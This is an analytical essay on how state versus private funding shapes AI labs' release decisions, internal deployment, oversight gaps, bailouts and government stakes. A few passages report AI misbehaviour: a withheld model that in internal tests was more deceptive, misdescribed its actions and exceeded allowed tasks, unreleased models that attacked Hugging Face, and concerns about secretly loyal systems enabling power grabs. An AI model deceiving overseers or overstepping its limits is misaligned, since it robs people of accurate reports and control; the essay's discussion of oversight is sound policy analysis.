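Most of the gain comes from approving one company for access, so a closed project can speed up its own chip supply without serving the public. The last few months of that gain are harder to get because manufacturing depends on a long chain of firms that supply machines, chemicals and memory, many of them abroad. Security officials would hesitate to give a foreign supplier access to a system they regarded as a weapon, and they might not know which small supplier was delaying the rest.

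A closed project could have very capable software while factories, laboratories and power grids worked much as before. A short takeoff would end before this held the project back, but in a ten-year takeoff, slower progress in chips and energy would eventually limit the software too.

The effect on everyone else would come sooner. When the project finally released its systems, businesses that had never used them would have to start learning how. Companies adopted coding agents within months of Opus 4.5's release, but they had already used weaker versions. Changing how a factory or hospital works also takes longer than changing how programmers work.

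Institutions would also have less time to prepare. Researchers in 17 of Field and colleagues' interviews worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Public use gives regulators, schools and courts some practice with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. It also lets criminals practice, which is the best reason to restrict systems that are good at attacking computers or designing viruses.

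A developer can also give some users more access than others. According to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), OpenAI filters risky cybersecurity requests from ordinary users but is expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives verified security specialists tools with fewer restrictions. A state project could offer similar access to the people who defend hospitals and power stations.

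IFP wants governments to be able to push AI companies towards wider use. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP's version of pacing would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of this research. A lab that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move chips and staff to safety work, serving users, or building applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor. A closed project would instead move chips and staff from such work into automated AI research.

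### How a gradual takeoff could look sudden

Labs have used their models before the public could. Stix and colleagues collected the few known cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Both companies wanted customers, so commercial pressure shortens the delay without removing it.

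A simple formula shows how the gap grows. Suppose that a project's algorithms become k times as efficient every year and that its last release was t years ago. Its algorithms are then

kᵗ

times as efficient as anything outsiders have seen. Stix and colleagues take k to be 3 at the usual pace. They also consider a lab whose AI speeds up its research so much that k rises to 9, which fits a year of ordinary progress into six months.

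| Time since the last release | Hidden gain when k = 3 | Hidden gain when k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 27 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 729 times |

At the faster pace, the six months that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 would hide almost twice as much progress as before. To outsiders, a project that stayed closed for three years and then revealed its best system would appear to have made its algorithms 729 times as efficient overnight, even though their efficiency had never grown by more than about 20% in a month.

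Outsiders would have some clues. They could see the project's data centres and estimate its electricity use, but they couldn't work out from either what the systems could do. Rival labs abroad might keep releasing models, from which outsiders could learn at least what was possible. Secrets also leak, so a foreign intelligence service might know more about the project than the voters who paid for it. Three of Field and colleagues' interviewees doubted that a lab could keep its lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal ideas and other researchers make the same discoveries.

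Even a lab with customers doesn't have to offer them its best model. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that labs will train a large model, keep it private, and use it to teach cheaper models that they sell. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, whether or not the public can use it too.

Insiders and outsiders already disagree about how fast AI is improving. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show progress speeding up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests had found no recent speedup by August 2026. The two groups use different tests, so the disagreement doesn't prove there is a hidden acceleration. Epoch AI couldn't run its tests if developers didn't release their models to the public.

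### Who could look inside

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators can learn a good deal about a public system from user reports, press coverage and competitors' analysis, even if its developer says nothing. With an internal system, regulators learn only what the developer chooses or is legally required to disclose.

The law requires fairly little. California makes large developers submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper found that the state doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for scientific research. The rules target companies, and California would struggle to enforce its law against a federal project.

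A project could publish evidence of its progress without selling anything. Anthropic disclosed detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a large jump in its ability to attack computer systems, before releasing the model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report such scores for every major internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The reports would also cover how long the models work without human direction and what share of internal inference runs on them. More sensitive details would go only to regulators or auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

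Disclosure is risky because a lab that announced it was moving most of its compute to internal research might push its competitors to do the same. A government would worry about foreign rivals reading its figures and could use that as a reason to publish nothing. Legislators could still put inspectors inside the project. As Kwon and Casper note, the American nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants who have immediate access to monitoring data.

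### The models that companies held back in 2026

Private funding doesn't guarantee release. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, although its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations in September, then to paying users, and limited how most of them could use its cybersecurity abilities. In October, according to The Next Web, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, so outsiders could check the proofs without being able to try the model.

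OpenAI also abandoned a plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score on OpenAI's new test, but that did not prevent these problems in the next model.

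OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users and developers (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises businesses frontier performance at a lower cost. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach "High" on the company's measure of how much AI can speed up AI research. An unreleased model could still have reached that level earlier.

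Companies can afford to withhold one model when they have others to sell. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10%. At the $50 billion run rate the company gave in October, a seven-week delay would have cost it about $0.7 billion. Closing all its products for seven weeks would have cost ten times as much and might have driven customers away permanently. Anthropic gave up even less in the short run by restricting Mythos Preview, because it had more demand for its other models than it could serve.

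The planned launch may have made OpenAI more careful. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A release date forces someone to decide whether a version is good enough. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems can keep changing without such dates, so a closed project would need to set its own. Stix and colleagues recommend testing systems for deception before anyone uses them internally. Keeping a model from the public doesn't make it safe, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased.

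### What it costs a state to wait

A state project could withhold every system it built from the public without losing income, and its research could continue at full speed. It could also stop building stronger systems for a while, but such a pause would give rivals time to catch up.

Forethought argues that a country with a larger lead can pause for longer. Merging the American labs might increase the lead by combining their compute, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own labs. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. A merger brings its progress forward by a year, as Berg and Ho estimate, but bureaucracy then delays it by four months. The American lead grows to ten months if China's response brings its own progress forward by six months, but shrinks to four if China gains a full year. Nobody knows which outcome is closer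 to the truth, and Forethought doesn't claim to know.

Even a longer lead might not result in a longer pause. If a government justifies the project as a race against China, its leaders will find it politically difficult to stop when caution matters most. A company under commercial pressure will also find it difficult to stop, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for the whole industry to slow down.

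Officials also have to show results. Without subscribers or revenue to point to, they would have to impress legislators with test scores, weapons or scientific discoveries. A pause produces none of these, and a committee looking for savings would notice that an idle cluster costs almost as much as a busy one. Congress cut NASA's budget even as the moon programme succeeded, so officials could hardly count on legislators to be patient with a paused AI project.

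Fear of blame could make officials more cautious about release. If they let the public use a system and someone built a weapon with it, voters would know whom to blame, but if they kept a useful medical system secret for a year, few people would know what they had missed. Since rivalry also pushes officials to keep building, the project could advance without outsiders seeing its progress.

A private lab that kept AI capable of AI research to itself might face interference from the state. Field and colleagues' interviewees often suggested that the government would step in, and one said the FBI would raid the lab. When the government owns the project, outsiders have to rely on courts, legislators and the press to challenge it.

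### The argument over a single Western project

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor pushing the project to sell its best systems, the few people who could use them would be further ahead of everyone else. Those people would also work closely with the government. In the worst case, Forethought fears, they could use their private access to seize power, and fewer independent experts could expose a system that was secretly loyal to them.

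Some readers thought this worry was misplaced. One argued that AI would spread eventually and that people could wait a few more years for it. Davidson and Hadshar answered that they feared a large imbalance of power, which could have lasting effects even if it was short. They weren't concerned about a few lost years of better products.

Another reader made a stronger case for a single project by comparing AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless, but some are systems that would turn against people, and one of those could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each draw has a 5% chance of disaster and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n draws is

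1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk is 5% for one draw, 14% for three and 26% for six. On this view, fewer projects mean less risk because there are fewer draws.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. One responsible lab could find a method that the others copied, or produce evidence of danger that convinced governments. A dangerous system might also do less harm if there were several powerful safe ones than if no other system matched it. In a later reply, the analysis's defenders still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

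The urn argument depends on how many risky systems people build, and a single project could build six in a row. The argument also doesn't support running a state project alongside the private labs, because that would add draws from the urn unless the government closed or restrained those labs.

Readers also disagreed about speed. One expected a single project to slow progress massively, citing nuclear fusion. In that reader's account, supporters of one large reactor design won most of the public funding for decades, and better designs may have gone unexplored. Another reader blamed the physics for fusion's slow progress, since the magnets and electronics that fusion companies use today didn't exist in the 1960s. Slower progress would leave more time for safety research, but Davidson and Hadshar didn't favour getting that time through bureaucracy, which might also make the safety work less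 competent.

Using numbers they admitted were invented, a reader assumed that spies would have a 50% chance of stealing from one central project, or a 33% chance of stealing from each of three projects. With three projects, the spies would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Davidson and Hadshar thought the government could protect between two and five projects to a high standard, which might make theft from each one much less likely.

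### A public project that lets people in

A publicly funded project can still give the public access to its models. In Davidson and Hadshar's open version of a single project, companies would compete to sell that access. The project itself would do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, and it would have to share models close to its best. Users would still find failures, suppliers could still use the models to build better chips, and outsiders could test what AI could do.

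To stop a leading project from getting too far ahead, they also suggest requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. At the tenfold yearly growth implied by Aschenbrenner's estimates, those models would be about a year behind, and if growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, they would be only six months behind. Setting the limit in effective compute shortens the delay automatically as AI improves faster, whereas a delay fixed in months would let the gap in ability widen.

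Forethought acknowledges that access to a project funded entirely by the government would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to withdraw. A frightened administration could end access in a week without losing any of the project's funding. If sales covered part of the budget, ending access would mean losing that revenue.

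## Arrangements that mix public and private money

Governments can support AI companies without paying all their costs. The table lists eight ways to do this, starting with those that leave most of the commercial loop intact.

| Arrangement | Who loses if demand fails | Does the developer still need public deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Government as customer | Investors and lenders | Yes, unless the state is its main customer |
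| Tax relief | Mostly investors | Yes |
| Loan guarantee | Shareholders, then taxpayers | Yes, though lenders worry less about sales |
| Equity stake | All shareholders, including taxpayers | Yes |
| Advance purchase commitment | Taxpayers, up to the promised sum | Only to cover its other costs |
| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | Taxpayers for the order, investors for the rest | Not for the ordered work |
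| Government-led consortium | Whoever funds it | Depends on who funds it |
| Full state ownership | Taxpayers | No |

The order is approximate because the size of each arrangement also matters. A state that bought most of a lab's output would change the lab more than one that owned 5% of its shares.

### Public customers and tax relief

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic earned roughly that much a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the Pentagon has little power over the labs as a customer.

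The US government has far more power over arms makers. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that it typically owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing but controls much of what they do, partly because it is their main buyer. It also places its own staff in their plants and restricts which foreigners can see their technology. A lab that depended on the state to the same degree could close its systems to the public and stay in business.

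Tax relief helps companies whether or not the state wants their products. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 billion of chips saves $21 billion in tax immediately, instead of $4.2 billion a year for five years. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, getting the savings early is worth about $3.5 billion, or 3.5% of the purchase. Only a company with taxable profits can use the whole deduction at once, so the rule helps Amazon more than a lab that is losing money.

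### What companies give the Genesis Mission

In the Genesis Mission, companies provide some of the support to the state. President Trump launched the programme in November 2025, and the Energy Department set up a consortium with private partners in February 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). In July the administration extended the programme to more than 15 agencies and announced the federal commitment of $5 billion.

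On 8 October eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Six other companies, including Amazon's cloud business, promised $50 million or $100 million each.

These pledges consist of computing credits and software tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House didn't explain how it valued them, how agencies would share them or how long they would last. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's contribution covers five years.

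Credits can cost a company much less than their stated value. Compute for paying customers cost Anthropic at most 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the compute for its $150 million pledge would cost about $22 million if the pledge is valued at normal prices. Anthropic would also give up some sales while capacity is short. Both Anthropic and Nvidia get something in return for their pledges. Lilly observes that Nvidia's pledge will lead a generation of American scientists to build their work on its chips and software.

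Many researchers want the Genesis Mission's support. The Energy Department received more than 5,000 proposals in the first year, its largest response ever, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). But the programme depends on commercial revenue, because its scientists use chips and models that companies developed for paying customers. If those customers left, the scientists would have fewer chips and models to use.

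### Loan guarantees

With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay lenders if a company can't. The expected cost is

expected cost = L × p × (1 − r)

where L is the size of the loan, p is the chance of default, and r is the share that lenders would recover by selling the company's assets. For $100 billion of data centre debt with a 10% chance of default and 40% recovery, the expected cost is $6 billion. American budget law generally counts this expected cost and not the whole loan, so Congress could support $100 billion of borrowing by appropriating $6 billion. If the company did default, taxpayers would lose $60 billion.

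If a government guaranteed a company's loans, lenders would have less reason to ask whether anyone wanted the product. This would weaken one commercial check on overbuilding but leave others in place, since the company would still need customers and its shareholders would still lose their money if it failed.

Direct federal lending to the AI supply chain has been small so far. *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, published by Mint, reports Defense Department loans of $620 million to Vulcan Elements, which makes magnets, and $80 million to ReElement Technologies, which purifies magnet materials. Private guarantees are far larger. The conservative columnist Horowitz writes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees, according to its latest accounts.

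Horowitz also cites a Reuters report on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Insuring the company's debt against default had come to cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year. If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies about a one-in-five chance of default within a year, although part of it is a premium for taking the risk. A government that guaranteed $10 billion of such debt for a year would be giving away insurance worth $1.3 billion.

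### The argument over rescuing AI companies

Politicians began arguing about bailouts before any large AI company had asked for one. In late October, a draft resolution by two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, became public. *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes the draft's demand that Congress "refuse to provide any additional funds" to firms facing collapse because of AI. The draft would have Congress help the people harmed by a crash.

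On 2 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said he saw no risk of a general sell-off. According to Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火* (2026), he argued that the industry had plenty of cash and its richest companies, which own shares and debt in the weaker ones, could buy or fund any that got into trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders thinks those richest companies should have to pay for any rescue. Common Dreams' *Too Big to Fail?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Big Tech "must bail them out, not taxpayers".

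Both ideas work best if one company fails while the others prosper. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% as investors sold AI shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in six weeks. Most of these companies still had large profits from other businesses, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt the rescuers too.

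A president's support for a company's chief executive is weak evidence that the government would pay the company's debts. A president can press a board to keep an executive without spending public money, whereas a bailout would put Treasury funds at risk.

Governments can also help companies through rules. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser regulation. They class a permitting bill passed by the Senate as covert because it would make data centres easier to build, though they acknowledge that it doesn't commit taxpayers to rescuing anyone. This use of "bailout" seems too broad. Faster permits lower the cost of expanding, but they don't help a company repay its lenders after it has lost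 its customers, and they might encourage companies to build more capacity than they can sell.

A government rescue might help investors more than it helps AI progress. When a data centre company goes bankrupt, its chips still work, and a new owner can buy them cheaply. The bankruptcy would mainly reduce orders for the next generation of chips, because lenders would become more careful. If investors expected a rescue, they would take larger risks beforehand, which is Kornai's soft budget constraint in a private industry.

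### Federal stakes in AI companies

The second Trump administration has bought stakes in private companies on a scale new for the United States. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News. Mint counts 43 announced deals, including rights to buy shares later, and cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that they cost about $30 billion in total.

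The largest chip deal was with Intel, in which the government agreed in August 2025 to invest $8.9 billion for just under 10% of the company. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion in 2026 and was about $41 billion after the autumn sell-off. It is still worth far more than the government's investment, but the fall shows how directly taxpayers now share the market's risk.

No frontier lab was on the lists, although government stakes in the labs had been under discussion for months. Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the AI companies. On 5 June, days after Sanders had made his case for public ownership, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

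Under a third proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not taking part. According to reports in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering 5% of the company and wanted other labs to contribute similar stakes.

Trump's later remarks were no firmer. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he told TIME when asked about OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November he said something similar about Nvidia, but Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) mentions no decision or earlier talks.

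These proposals would affect compute in different ways. If the government buys new shares from a company, the company receives cash it can spend on chips. A donation of shares raises no cash, so at a valuation of $1 trillion, donating 5% would give the public $50 billion of stock but add nothing to the company's budget for chips. A compulsory transfer of 50% would also halve existing investors' share of future profits. New investors could pay less for their shares to make up for that transfer, but if they feared a second one, they would want a higher return, which would make outside capital, the K in the earlier equation, more expensive.

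If the government owns a stake in an AI company, the company still depends on sales, and the government now benefits from them too. An official deciding whether a dangerous model should be released would then work for one of the company's owners. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects more generally that a government shouldn't own part of a company it regulates, since it could favour that company over its competitors.

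DeHaven also says the administration built its portfolio without approval from Congress. In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorised the programme through which the government supported hundreds of banks. He expects the Democrats to investigate the stakes after they take over in January.

### Promises to buy and orders to supply

An advance purchase commitment moves the risk of weak demand to the state before anyone builds anything. In 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred stock in the rare earths company MP Materials. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet materials for ten years. When the market price is lower, the government pays the difference:

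payment = (guaranteed price − market price) × quantity

A similar guarantee could cover compute. Suppose the state promised the owners of a million H100s $2 an hour for each chip, and the market price fell to $1.20. The state would owe them 80 cents an hour per chip, or about $7 billion a year. The data centres would stay open, but the labs renting from them would still need enough revenue from customers to cover the $1.20 an hour. To protect a lab, the state would have to promise to buy AI services. In the earlier example, where a company ordered $60 billion of compute and earned only $50 billion, a standing order for another $10 billion would cover the rest of the compute bill but not staff pay.

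Priority orders under the Defense Production Act go further because the supplier can't refuse. The government pays for what it ordered, but a lab that had to move chips from its subscribers to the Pentagon could lose those subscribers for good. Horowitz, citing the Washington Post, writes that Pentagon officials discussed using the act to pressure Nvidia's board.

### Cutting revenue without replacing it

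A government can weaken the commercial loop without spending anything. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, one of its Claude models. The directive reduced what Anthropic could sell and provided no public money in return.

The earlier equation, S = aR + K, shows how such an order can affect compute spending. Suppose a lab earns $4 billion a month, spends 55% of its revenue on compute, and gets a quarter of its sales from one model. Suspending that model costs the lab $1 billion a month, of which $550 million would have gone to compute. Some customers may switch to the lab's other models, which would reduce the loss. Investors might cover the rest if they expected the suspension to be short, but they might also worry that other models would be suspended.

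Anthropic withstood the suspension. Its revenue still grew quickly in the third quarter, and it already had more demand than it could serve. A lab with a single important product and less cash would have been in much more danger.

Restrictions can also affect where companies build. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" on 20 November for American companies that build data centres abroad. If he followed through, labs would have to find more of their power and land in the United States, where both are already hard to get.

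### Public money in China and Europe

China's largest public funds support chipmaking more than AI models. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. That is around a fifth of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026, and the fund will spend it over many years. A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.

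Chinese labs have mostly relied on private owners and customers. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early research. Zhipu, which sells AI models and services to businesses, had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024, compared with $386 million for Anthropic. In March 2025, investors including state-backed funds from the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu, over three times its 2024 revenue. At that stage, public capital could matter more to a Chinese lab than customers did, though Chinese labs' sales have probably grown a great deal since.

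Zhipu kept selling its models after receiving that support and published the weights of many of them, so China is a counterexample to the idea that labs with state money stop releasing their systems. However, the state held only partial stakes, and the labs still competed with one another for users.

The European Union shares the cost of computing centres with private partners and national governments. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for its delayed AI gigafactories, about a tenth of Amazon's planned investment for 2026. The EU has also selected 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and startups access to public supercomputers. These centres exist to serve outside users, so closing them to the public would defeat their purpose.

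### How likely is a government-led project?

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to estimate how likely the US government was to lead the decisive AI project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the results. The policy experts had worked for organisations such as the CIA, the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

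The question was about the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast, so that a team using it for one week could match the work a team without it does in ten weeks. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Participants had to assume that the system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035.

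The median estimate was 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts, an average of 34%. Participants also divided the total between five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Private lab nationalised during development | 4% |
| Private lab compelled by law | 3% |

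Four participants favoured the consortium because the government wouldn't want to pick a winner and could use talent from several companies. One pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination, not public money. In that case the labs' owners would keep paying and would still need customers or patient investors. Others thought rivalry between the companies would make cooperation difficult.

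The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant was estimating what a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would say, so the interval's width reflects how much participants thought they might be missing. Discussion did not narrow the average interval, which was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end, and most people finished close to their first estimates.

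The organisers also showed participants 35 past American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI developments. A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally gave a probability of 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the average forecast stayed well below 59%.

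The forecast is limited evidence about funding because the question was about who controls a project and gets the model. A contractor could meet the definition and still sell a version of the model to the public. Only the government laboratory and the nationalised lab, together 8%, clearly require state ownership. The government laboratory category also includes a private lab that the government takes over before the project starts.

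Since the workshop, private spending has grown enormously and Congress hasn't funded a rival project, so a government laboratory looks even less likely than it did then. A consortium that the companies paid for wouldn't need a new government budget, and a frightening incident could lead them to form one.

### The case for keeping private capital

Bostrom argues for keeping AGI development in companies that people around the world can invest in. His Open Global Investment model, which could involve one company or several, would keep the commercial loop and add stronger corporate governance, government safety rules and guarantees against confiscation. He sees it as close to the existing arrangement, so adopting it would partly mean resisting nationalisation.

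He lists practical advantages. Corporate law already exists, whereas a national or international project would need new institutions. Private investors would pay, so the government wouldn't have to find huge sums. Foreign powers and their wealthy citizens could own shares, which might make them less inclined to sabotage the leading project or race against it. US investors would also have a financial reason to oppose a government seizure.

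To limit foreign control, the company could separate voting power from the right to profits. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone could buy shares with one vote each, and citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework could buy shares with ten votes each. A third class of shares, partly for founders, would carry a thousand votes each. A country's total holding might be limited to a set share, such as 20%.

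Bostrom also claims that his model would distribute ownership more equally than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share a project equally and everyone else has nothing, then

G = 1 − p

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all owned equal shares of a project, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

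The comparison depends on AI shares being spread as widely as shares in general. Founders, employees and a few large investors hold much of a typical lab, so the real figure for such a lab could be above 0.96. Anthropic's listing made its shares available to many more people, but most of the world's population still can't afford any. Bostrom acknowledges this inequality and argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. He adds that governments would tax the profits and could spend the money on people who own nothing.

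His proposed protections against seizure would be hard to introduce in the United States of late 2026. One is to place some data centres abroad, which President Trump has threatened to punish. Another is for leaders to promise not to nationalise AI companies, but Trump keeps raising the possibility of taking stakes in them. A voluntary sale to the government would not be a seizure, but investors might doubt that it was voluntary if the president had asked for it.

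Four of the workshop's participants expected the government to let companies lead rather than run a project itself, out of market principles or because it lacks expertise. Three thought it was more likely to acquire a powerful system after a company had built it. If officials mainly want access to the best AI, buying it later would be much cheaper than paying for its development. But this would not address Aschenbrenner's concern that foreign spies could steal the system first, so the government might still have to impose strict security on the companies.

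Bostrom's model protects investors' ownership better than it protects their revenue. He would let the government block unsafe products and stop the development of stronger models until they met safety standards, and he expects it to consider restricting sales of the best systems both at home and abroad. An order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 would therefore fit his model. Investors could keep all their shares while the company lost the sales it was counting on to pay for its chips.
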